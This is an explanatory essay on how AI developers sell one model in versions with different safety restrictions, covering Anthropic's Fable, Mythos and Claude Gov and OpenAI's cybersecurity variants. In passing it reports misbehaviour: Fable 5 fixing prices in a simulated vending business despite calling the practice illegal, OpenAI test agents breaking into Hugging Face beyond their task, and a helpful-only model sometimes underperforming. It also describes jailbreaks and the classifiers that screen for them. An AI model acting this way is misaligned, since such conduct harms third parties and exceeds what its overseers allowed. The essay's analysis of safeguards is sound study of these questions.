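# Offering One AI Model in Versions with Different Safety Restrictions: Identity, Cost and Credibility

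## How one large model becomes several products

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and sell access to them over the internet. They now also sell versions of a single model under different names, with different limits for different kinds of customers. Anthropic offers Claude Fable to the general public and Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, to specialists it has vetted. It also has a separate line, Claude Gov, for US national security agencies. OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to security professionals. Whether such versions are different products or one product with different settings depends on how the developer builds the model and at what stage it adds the restrictions.

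### From training text to product

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, usually many billions of them. The weights determine how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training software checks which word came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable.

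The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and programming languages but only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may write four more questions in the same style, as if continuing an exam paper. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model in 2023, mentions that outside experts looking for dangerous behaviour found base GPT-4 hard to use effectively.

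Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answers they prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Post-training can also teach a model to refuse requests. If the developer keeps a copy of the base model, it can post-train that copy differently, so one pretraining run can produce several models.

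Customers rarely use a model's weights alone. When someone types a question into a chat app, the company's software puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question and runs the whole text through the weights. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers, can stop the exchange. Customers have also agreed to a usage policy, the contract terms on what they may use the model for.

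### Six places to put a restriction

A safeguard is any measure that limits what users can get from a model. To safeguard GPT-4, OpenAI reduced the amount of some content in the pretraining data, trained the model to refuse certain requests, built classifiers and enforced usage policies. A system prompt can also restrict a model, as can an adjustment that the operator applies while the model runs. The table assumes that the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, because anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model or run it without a prompt or classifier.

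| Where the restriction sits | Do the weights change? | Who can lift it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | The developer, by training on what it left out | Slowest: it takes new training, perhaps from the start |
| Post-training | Yes | The developer, by training again | After a further, shorter training run |
| Adapter or other adjustment at run time | The main weights stay as they are | Whoever operates the model | As fast as a software change |
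| System prompt | No | Whoever writes the prompt | Almost at once |
| Outside classifier | No | The developer, for everyone or for one approved customer | Almost at once, plus any time for vetting |
| Usage policy | No | The parties to the contract | As soon as they agree |

A programmer might paste part of a web server's code into the model, ask it to find a security flaw, and then ask for a program that exploits it. People who test systems with the owner's permission find flaws and write exploits every week, and intruders need to do the same.

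**Training data.** The developer chooses what the model learns from before anyone types this request. OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic text in GPT-4's pretraining data, and a developer could do the same with writing on how to break into computers. But skills overlap. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model than Fable, directly on offensive cyber tasks. The word "tasks" suggests practice exercises more than reading material, which would put this example close to post-training. In a test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws at nearly the rate of Mythos 5 but did much worse at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that the model improved at such work by becoming more capable in general. That makes sense, since a model that reads code well will notice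 mistakes in it. Our programmer would get a good answer to the first half of the request and a weaker one to the second. Because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the missing training.

During post-training, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples paired with answers that decline, until it is likely to decline such requests itself. This refusal is built into the weights, so every copy of the model has it without extra software. But OpenAI pointed out in the GPT-4 system card that refusals at this level "can impact all uses" of the model, so a security tester with signed authorisation is refused along with an intruder. To serve the tester, the developer must train another version or undo the refusal.

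A refusal also leaves the skill in the model's weights, so a clever prompt may still elicit it. Anthropic tried to reduce the skill itself with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. ITPro reports that during training, the company experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without lowering its other capabilities. Anthropic still added blocking safeguards to the finished model.

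An operator can adjust a model at run time without changing its stored weights, which are arranged in large tables, or matrices. A common kind of adapter leaves a weight matrix *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns, unchanged but uses *W* + *BA* in the calculation. Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. If *d* and *k* are both 8,192 and *r* is 16, *W* holds about 67 million numbers and the adapter about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. The operator trains only *B* and *A*, and can apply them to one customer's request and leave them off for the next. A steering vector, which is simpler, is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal activity partway through the calculation to push the output towards or away from some kind of behaviour.

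Anthropic used methods of this type when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, to make the model less useful for building rival frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which lists "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (the last includes training adapters and similar methods) and states that users would not see the intervention. Under the same approach, our programmer would receive a worse exploit, presented with the model's usual confidence. Many users objected to the secrecy. Gizmodo reports that the company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible. The announcement came on the evening after the launch, and by 11 June Anthropic had rewritten the system card to describe a visible safeguard instead of the hidden one. A restriction in the main weights could hardly have been replaced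 so quickly.

Adding a line such as "do not write exploit code" to the system prompt suits quick fixes, because it requires no training and takes effect with the next conversation. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt of its own chat app, and left the retraining to future models. But businesses that build on the model usually write their own system prompts, so they would not get this fix. A written instruction also doesn't bind the model the way a software block does, and a persistent user may find a phrasing that gets past it.

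**Outside classifier.** Fable 5 checks for cyber misuse in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a separate language model. The results of both stages determine whether the conversation is blocked. Although the probe reads the model's internal activity, neither stage changes the model's weights. In the apps, a flagged request then falls back to a less capable model (Opus 4.8 at the time of release), and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software receive a refusal with a reason code unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

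Whether the programmer's request is blocked depends on its exact wording, because Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes. Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified is "benign" and should pass. Finding a flaw that other widely available models could also find is "low-risk dual use"; many such requests pass, but Anthropic blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. Writing an exploit or finding flaws that other models would miss is "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. The fourth class, prohibited use, includes things like ransomware.

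These boundaries can change quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Providers can also loosen the boundaries for individual customers through what are called trusted access programmes. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and can later narrow or withdraw the access it grants.

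**Usage policy.** An approved customer must still follow the whole usage policy. If our programmer uses the exploit against a stranger's server, that is a breach of contract, whether or not any software detects it. A contract is less effective when the developer can't see how the customer uses the model. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (the US defence department). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy for the department's work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the department used the model. The department's terms were also different. As of January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations, so a request for an exploit could fall within them.

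### Configurations and variants

The six places fall into two groups, with one awkward case between them. Two versions with identical weights that differ only in the safeguards around them are configurations of one model. If further training has changed the weights of one version, that version is a variant. Comparing the two weight files number by number could show whether the weights differ, but only the developer can do this, because the companies that sell these versions do not release the files.

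The difference matters most when somebody lifts a restriction. Switching off a classifier makes the model's full abilities available at once, because the classifier never removed them. A variant may have nothing to switch off, and its training may have removed a skill, added one, or changed something that nobody thought to test.

In June, Anthropic called Fable and Mythos "configurations", and in November *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) still called them "the same underlying model". A model could have more than two configurations. At the June launch, Anthropic planned another for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

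Anthropic also used a variant of the same model that it never sold. This helpful-only version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests, was used to test biological risk so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. It still showed some tendency to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic thinks this affected its conclusions only slightly. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, but it would have been unnecessary if the two versions had been configurations of the same trained model.

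An adapter fits neither definition neatly. It leaves the main weights unchanged, and the operator can remove it to restore the original model exactly. While it is attached, however, its extra trained weights take part in the calculation, much as they would in a variant. It is best to label adapters separately and check what each one does.

Developers made freer and safer versions of one model before the current product lines existed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and more than fifty outside experts helped it look for risks before the release in March 2023. The GPT-4 system card compares two versions. GPT-4-early was trained to follow instructions and had minimal safety measures, while GPT-4-launch had further training for helpfulness and harmlessness, plus other safeguards. Both went through post-training but ended up with different weights, so they are variants. OpenAI found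 the launch version much safer in most cases, though some of that improvement may come from safeguards outside the weights. OpenAI used GPT-4-early to study the model's risks with few safeguards in place, whereas freer versions now have customers.

Offering one model in several versions raises questions of identity, cost and credibility. Versions with identical weights are hard to call separate models, but a little retraining changes the weights without obviously making a new model. A training run costs much more than a new system prompt, which is nearly free, but every version needs testing and upkeep. It is also unclear whether people can trust the restricted version. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* takes the hidden safeguard on Fable 5 as proof that a developer's training targets cannot by themselves guarantee how a model will behave, because someone can alter its behaviour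 after training, while it runs. Members of the public see only the answers, which may come from the same weights that vetted customers use with the blocks removed, and the developer decides who those customers are.

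## The view that the versions are one model with different safeguards

On the simplest view, a model is its weights, and anything added around them is not part of the model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest example. In the June 2026 system card for version 5, Anthropic wrote that Fable "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", and in September it described the weights of version 5.1 as "identical". Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos for a customer by switching off certain classifiers, without any further training.

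The argument is strongest for ordinary requests. Suppose one customer asks Fable to plan a holiday and another asks Mythos. No classifier fires, so the same weights process both requests. The answers can still differ because the system prompts may differ and the software picks among likely next words partly at random. But nothing inside the model differs between Fable and Mythos during those conversations, so anyone who counts them as two models has to identify a difference elsewhere.

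Whatever the model has learned, including bad habits, is therefore present under both names. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses, put Fable 5 in charge of vending machines in competition with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable was the only one of the three to start fixing prices, and did so after describing the practice in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". No request fell back to another model during the test, so Anthropic could treat it as a test of the Mythos 5 model.

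Reporters and reviewers have mostly accepted this account. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* described the underlying model as the same on launch day. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card on the forum LessWrong, calls the two "the same model under the hood", with classifiers "superimposed" on Fable. An earlier review there, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls Fable "a distinct model option", but the phrase refers to customers' choice of products, since those who disliked the new safeguards could stay with Opus 4.8 on the old terms. All of them rely on Anthropic's word, since outsiders cannot compare the weight files.

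### What happens when a classifier fires

Fable 5 came out with new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of rival frontier models. The cybersecurity safeguard is the two-stage check described earlier. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, then added variations that imitate the jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) that worry it most, as well as attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because large-scale abuse depends on them.

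In the Claude apps, Opus 4.8 takes over a flagged request. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it may still decline. Customers whose own software uses the model through the API get a refusal by default. They can program their software to try another model or have Anthropic's servers switch automatically, in which case the response records the change. In some other Claude interfaces, the switch is automatic and customers cannot turn it off.

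The classifier may trigger late in a long task. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts by Fable 5, but on average only after 27 turns, and until then the user had the full model.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable's performance was "effectively the same as that of Mythos 5". Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Under a new rule, Anthropic would store all traffic for both versions for 30 days. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first and expected needless fallbacks to decline.

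The 5 per cent is an average over everyone, with wide variation around it. The figures below all come from Anthropic, but they measure different things.

| What people or testers were doing with Fable 5 | How often the safeguards stopped it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, early data | Under 5 per cent of sessions |
| Running a simulated vending business | Never |
| General command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 20.9 per cent of trials |
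| Seeking help with misuse, in simulated conversations | Over half of conversations |
| Writing browser exploits (ExploitBench) | 407 of 410 attempts |

Somebody who writes marketing copy may never see a fallback, while somebody who maintains network software may see several a day.

Anthropic also ran cyber evaluations at launch with the safeguards on, and set Fable to block flagged requests without passing them to Opus. Fable made no progress on the tasks, although the test did not include attempts to get round the safeguards. When fallback is on, Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests, and Anthropic concluded that Fable's cyber performance is "nearly identical to Opus 4.8". Opus 4.8 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. In a test on an old version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4 per cent of 250 trials, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. The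 statement in Axios that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests is therefore a little too strong.

The arrangement has continued through two updates, apart from a suspension of both versions over the summer after an export directive. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September at an unchanged price, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because people who lack the source code are more likely to be attackers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports Anthropic's own figures of 60 per cent fewer false alarms from the cyber safeguards and 85 per cent fewer from the biology safeguards on harmless questions.

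Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a lower price of $8 and $40 for the current version. Most Claude apps send requests flagged by the cyber safeguards to Opus 4.8 and those flagged by the biology safeguards to the newer Opus 5. API customers still have to set up the fallback themselves.

### Lifting one block and keeping another

Each safeguard covers a separate subject, so Anthropic can lift one and leave the rest on. Four subjects give 16 (2⁴) possible combinations of safeguards, and Anthropic has two names for them.

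Anthropic used the names loosely when it described the access it planned for biologists. In one passage of the launch announcement, it called this access Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still in place. In another, it listed the same researchers among the future users of Mythos 5. If Fable and Mythos were separate models, one of these descriptions would have to be wrong. On the one-model view, the inconsistency is harmless because both descriptions refer to the same weights with the same safeguards in place.

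By September Anthropic had settled on the name Mythos and was setting up two programmes for access to it. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted applicants, and the Cyber Verification Program was to do the same for the cyber safeguards "in the near future". A biologist and a security tester could then both use Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic blocked different requests for each. According to paddo, the life sciences programme began with US organisations only. The cyber programme now covers Mythos 5.2 and two cheaper models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so those two models also come in more than one configuration.

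Some customers benefit from the less restricted configuration without using it directly. Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. These customers see the model's findings but, as paddo points out, cannot write its prompts. The public, vetted specialists and this scanner all use the same weights, and the surrounding software determines what each can do with them.

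### Whether a test of Mythos also holds for Fable

The shared weights save Anthropic some testing. In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, and inferred that Fable's level "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same.

That inference is sound for every request the model answers itself. It does not cover the requests that go to Opus. If *p* is the share of requests that fall back, then Fable's average behaviour is

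(1 − *p*) × (Mythos, on the requests it keeps) + *p* × (Opus, on the requests it receives).

Anthropic made the same point in the system card, describing Fable's overall behaviour as generally "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8". In ordinary use, Opus answers only a small share of the requests sent to Fable, so Mythos is a good guide to Fable's behaviour. But that share rises as requests begin to look dangerous, and those requests matter most in a safety test. In one attack test on coding, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1, according to paddo. Results for Mythos alone would have been nearly useless for predicting Fable's results in that test.

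It therefore matters which configuration Anthropic used for each test. It ran the cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, to find out what the weights could do. It also used Mythos 5 for the automated tests on novel biological weapons and for the main alignment assessment, in which a version of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 itself conducted about 2,900 investigations looking for bad behaviour. These results describe the weights without safeguards. Few customers get the model in that form, because even the version of Mythos on sale has safeguards, though looser ones.

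Anthropic ran both versions through its standard tests of harmful requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 96.94 per cent of single requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09 per cent, each with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Adding the Claude app's system prompt, a page of written instructions, raised Fable's figure to 98.51 per cent. The test covered 16 policy areas, most of them outside the new classifiers' subjects, and on it the system prompt made more difference than the classifiers that separate the two products.

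Anthropic also ran a smaller alignment test on Fable 5 with its safeguards on. The test used about 440 investigations, all from the part of the main assessment that tries to elicit misuse, and limited the investigating model to 50 actions in each. Fable appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which also had their usual safeguards on. Over half of Fable's conversations fell back to Opus, so much of this result is due to the classifiers. Anthropic did not include Mythos, so the test could not show how much Fable and Mythos differ. The test also did not look for misbehavior that a model starts by itself, like the price-fixing.

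In September Anthropic came closer to a direct comparison, with about 720 investigations of each version. Fable 5.1 was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1. According to a passage of the system card that paddo quotes, this is because the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Mythos did slightly worse on forbidden cyberattacks because it ran without the cyber classifiers. It kept the other classifiers, which could end a conversation but not hand it to another model, so the investigations did not fully isolate the effect of the safeguards.

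Still, the result supports Anthropic's use of the word "similar". It also shows that the version with more safeguards need not behave better in every respect. Anthropic adds that a bad answer from Opus is less useful to an attacker because Opus is the weaker model. That is a fair point about harm, but it doesn't make the answer better aligned.

### The objection that users receive different performance

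Customers pay for answers and never see the weights. If Fable does worse than Mythos on the same task at the same price, a customer has some reason to call it a different product, regardless of whether the weights are the same. Anthropic's scores, in per cent, show how often Fable does worse.

| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
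| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder command-line work) | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 5.2 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 0.7 |

The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proof and graphics chip performance. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each task and Fable 5.1 fifteen times. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference. If the two versions were equal, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. The gap is probably real, but paddo treats it as more certain than that.

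Anthropic replies that the classifiers cause the gap. In a footnote on the launch page for 5.1, which paddo quotes, the company wrote that the gap "reflects the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test with older classifiers than those it released. If so, customers may have had a smaller gap from launch.

The other scores fit this explanation. The two versions are level on software repair and computer use. Anthropic found a gap of 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where 20.9 per cent of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If Fable matched Mythos on all the other trials, it must have scored about 18 points lower on these (3.7 ÷ 0.209). Opus 4.8 working alone was only 5.3 points behind Mythos on the full test. Perhaps the classifiers flag tasks that Opus finds unusually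 hard, or perhaps a handover in the middle of a task lowers the score. The 18-point figure is rough because it rests on a few hundred trials. It would be better to compare the two versions only on trials where no classifier fired, but the published averages do not allow this.

The reply explains the gap convincingly, but customers still get the lower performance. As paddo observes, none of the subjects in Terminal-Bench 4.0 is cybersecurity, so the cyber safeguards reduced performance on work they were never supposed to affect. On paddo's account, people buy a composite of model, classifier and fallback. In June, Anthropic gave no score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, where a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that sort of work.

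A composite is also hard to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a score without the classifiers describes a version the public cannot use, while a score with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes them. Anthropic has already loosened the biology safeguards on Fable 5 without giving the model a new number.

A model's score also depends on how the test treats safeguard interventions. paddo reports that on some tests Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero wherever the safeguards intervened, although a customer with fallback switched on would have received an answer from Opus. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted fallback answers from Opus when it assessed Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this combination still came first on the firm's index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8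 alone.

On Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, most of the scores in Fable's column are for Fable with its safeguards on, but the cybersecurity and protein design scores are for Mythos 5.2. The page labels these scores, but a hurried reader could easily mistake them for the performance a Fable subscriber gets.

All of this is consistent with the one-model view, because that view is about weights and the objection is about a service. Its proponents can also argue that better classifiers would close such a gap without further training of the model, whereas two models that had diverged in training would need more training to close it. The 0.7-point gap for version 5.2 is compatible with that argument, although it comes from a different test and cannot show a trend.

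### Copying and rival AI development

The same method also applies to risks unrelated to hacking or disease. One of Fable 5's classifiers screens for distillation, the training of a new model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic had earlier found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and it fears that the copies would lack safeguards. The danger comes from collecting many answers, since any single request might be innocent. When the classifier flags a request as part of such an attempt, Opus 4.8 answers it, so the person collecting the answers gets them from a weaker model.

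Another classifier covers the development of frontier language models. Anthropic's examples include software for preparing and running pretraining, systems for spreading training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and the classifier is aimed at the people most willing to ignore those terms. It should not affect most AI research. Neither safeguard needs a separate set of weights, so a version of Fable without them would again be a configuration of the same model.

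The block on AI development fits this description only in its present form. The hidden form, which Anthropic withdrew in June, could have changed the model's own computation through steering vectors or an adapter. The first edition of the system card had a footnote about the alignment of models under that safeguard, but Anthropic deleted it as no longer relevant once flagged requests went to Opus instead. The footnote was needed because the argument from Mythos to Fable depends on the same computation producing both sets of answers. An adapter would have made the computation different without changing any of the main weights.

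## The view that a retrained version is a different model

Unlike Fable and Mythos, OpenAI's cybersecurity models differ from its general models in their training, so changing the software around a general model does not produce a cybersecurity model. People who regard a retrained version as a different model reason from cases like this. The retrained version accepts requests that the original refuses, test results for the original may not apply to it, and the developer has to decide separately who may use it.

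### OpenAI's cybersecurity models

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), calling it "a variant of GPT‑5.4 trained to be cyber-permissive". It made the model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. One aim was for the model to refuse less often when security professionals ask for legitimate help. This partly reversed the cyber-specific safety training that OpenAI had been giving its models since GPT-5.2.

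The other aim was to add abilities, above all the analysis of compiled software. Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into machine instructions that people find very hard to read. Makers of malware don't share their source code, so an analyst has to work backwards from the compiled program. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.4-Cyber could help analysts check compiled programs for malware or vulnerabilities. Anthropic instead controls this activity in Fable with a classifier.

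OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February. Anyone who passed the programme's identity checks got existing models with fewer interruptions from safeguards. Only users in the highest tiers, who had given further proof that they defend systems for a living, could get GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI began with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned of limits on uses it could not observe, such as those where it keeps no record of the customer's data.

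OpenAI explained the stricter treatment by saying that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of its ordinary models, but that models trained to be more permissive "require more restrictive deployments and appropriate controls". When a model refuses far fewer requests, the developer has to rely more on vetting and monitoring users.

In May OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The announcement, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. GPT-5.5 with trusted access, which mainly loosens the classifiers, writes the exploit. When the user then asks to try it on a live website,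 GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking live targets and uses it to break into a test server. Looser classifiers were enough for the first request, but the second needed a retrained model.

OpenAI measured this difference for the next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. By then it had two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer safeguards that screen cyber requests, and Red gives them the cyber models. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced cyber requests each version completed.

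| Version | What sets it apart | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | 1.5 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Same model, outer safeguards removed | 2.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Earlier model, retrained for cyber work | 57.3 per cent |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Sol, retrained for cyber work | 95.0 per cent |

Removing the outer safeguards from Sol raised its figure by half a point, and retraining raised it by another 93 points. Almost all of the restriction on these requests was therefore in the model itself, so a customer who needed answers to them needed a retrained model. This is the best evidence for the different-model view, although OpenAI wrote the test and built it from advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining administrator privileges. A security team would notice a much smaller difference in its everyday work, and OpenAI recommends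 that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue.

Retraining affected skill less consistently. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. But on the harder ExploitBench, Sol did best within the standard 300-turn limit, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November 2026, and this time OpenAI added a limit as well as skills. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) connects this training with an incident in July, when agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then designed a test that gives the model a difficult target surrounded by services that are easy to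 break into, and counts an attack on any of those services as a violation. GPT-5.6-Cyber committed a violation in 5.51 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent, and never when OpenAI added written safety instructions. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-6 Astra, the newer general model from which OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber. Even so, GPT-6 Cyber is more than a general model with some restrictions removed, because OpenAI trained it both to refuse less and to respect the boundaries of a job.

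OpenAI still offers vetted users two Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red. Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and investigating incidents, and OpenAI is extending early access to Astra through it. Red is for people who simulate attacks. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber is opening to every Red customer, while GPT-6 Cyber went first to a selected group and is due to reach the rest of the tier within weeks. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from networks OpenAI has approved. Individual users of either tier have needed a hardware security key since September.

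Google's arrangement is closer to Anthropic's. The company lets vetted defenders use its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic also makes a separate line of models, but for a customer rather than a profession. It describes the Claude Gov models as "built exclusively for U.S. national security customers", who gave feedback on their needs. The models refuse less when handling classified information. They are also better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, cybersecurity data, and the languages and dialects that matter to these customers.

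The announcement lists these results but doesn't explain the training behind them. A new system prompt might reduce refusals, but it could hardly teach a model a dialect, so Claude Gov is very probably a variant. Anthropic also gave the Claude Gov models the same safety testing as its other models. For Fable, it could infer some of the safety results from tests of Mythos, but such inferences are much weaker when the weights differ.

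Claude Gov also has different protections. In its August 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude and noted that Claude Gov has some of them too. The innermost layer is the training that makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. The court did not specify how much of that training Claude Gov shares.

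Anthropic also has safeguards around the commercial model that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The last layer is the usage policy. The policy for the Department of War's work allows more than the commercial one, including analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic told the court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had never tested Claude for either use, so the safety testing of Claude Gov presumably did not cover them.

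The monitor can't block requests and Anthropic can't enforce the policy by technical means, so any refusal a Claude Gov user meets must come from the model or from software that the government or its contractors control. Training therefore matters more than it does for Fable, where a classifier may catch what the model lets through.

An incident in 2025 helps explain why an agency might want its own version. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the general commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Government lawyers later raised the incident repeatedly in the lawsuit over Anthropic's usage limits. The court attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the commercial model instead of a tailored Claude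 Gov model, and found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or disliked the solution.

The ruling does not record whether the solution involved any retraining. Anthropic may have only adjusted a safeguard for one customer, as it now does for vetted biologists. The CDC clearly needed a model that behaved differently from the public version, but that doesn't necessarily require different weights.

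Claude Gov also seems to fall outside Claude's constitution. Anthropic wrote that document for its "mainline, general-access" models, and Claude Gov is neither mainline nor open to the public. Anthropic may have trained it towards much the same values, but outsiders can't infer that from the constitution.

That wording fits Mythos badly. Mythos is not a general-access product, but it has the same weights as Fable, and Anthropic trained those weights towards the constitution. If coverage depends on access, the constitution covers Fable but not Mythos. It makes more sense to decide by a model's training, which would group Mythos with Fable. Where Claude Gov would fall is unknown.

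### Helpful-only versions

Laboratories also make helpful-only versions of models for their own use, by retraining them or leaving out part of the training, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capability High, one level below the top of its scale, but the model completed only 1.5 per cent of the advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's test. Anyone who took that figure as a measure of skill would have thought the model nearly harmless.

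Anthropic estimated that the helpful-only version's remaining reluctance had only a slight effect on the biological tests for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card. But any effect would have made the model look less dangerous than it was, and even a slight underestimate could matter because the main conclusion was close. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

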